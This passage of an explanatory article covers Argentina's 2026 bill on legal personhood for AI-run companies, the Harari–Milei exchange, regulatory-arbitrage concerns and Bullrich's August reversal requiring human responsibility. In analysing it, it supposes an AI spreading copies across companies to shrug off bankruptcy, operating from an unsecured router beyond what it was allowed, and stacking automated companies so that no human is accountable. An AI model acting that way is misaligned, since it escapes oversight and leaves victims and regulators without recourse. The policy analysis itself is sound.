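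The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan, arguing among other things that nobody can send an AI to prison. President Javier Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a victim is better off with a company whose assets a court can seize than with no protection. He added that if bankruptcy is death for an AI, as Harari also says, AI companies should be more cautious than human executives, who risk only prison. Milei is right that a legal person with assets makes compensation easier, but his prediction of caution assumes that the company and the AI are the same unit. If copies of the AI run other companies, one bankruptcy may do it little harm.

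Milei's government hopes to attract AI businesses from abroad. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban companies run by algorithms, worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that large countries could deny such companies market access and computing power unless they registered properly. This could work if a company needs American customers, but could be less effective if all it needs is an unsecured router.

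By August the government had changed its mind about companies with no human involvement. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced on 19 August that a person would have to be responsible for each automated company. The bill was still in committee, without final wording, and the full Senate was not going to debate it before the second week of September.

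Bullrich spoke of physical people being responsible, but she also suggested that the management should include at least one *legal* person, which can be a company. If the final wording let another automated company fill that role, an investigator could follow the chain of responsibility from company to company without reaching a human.
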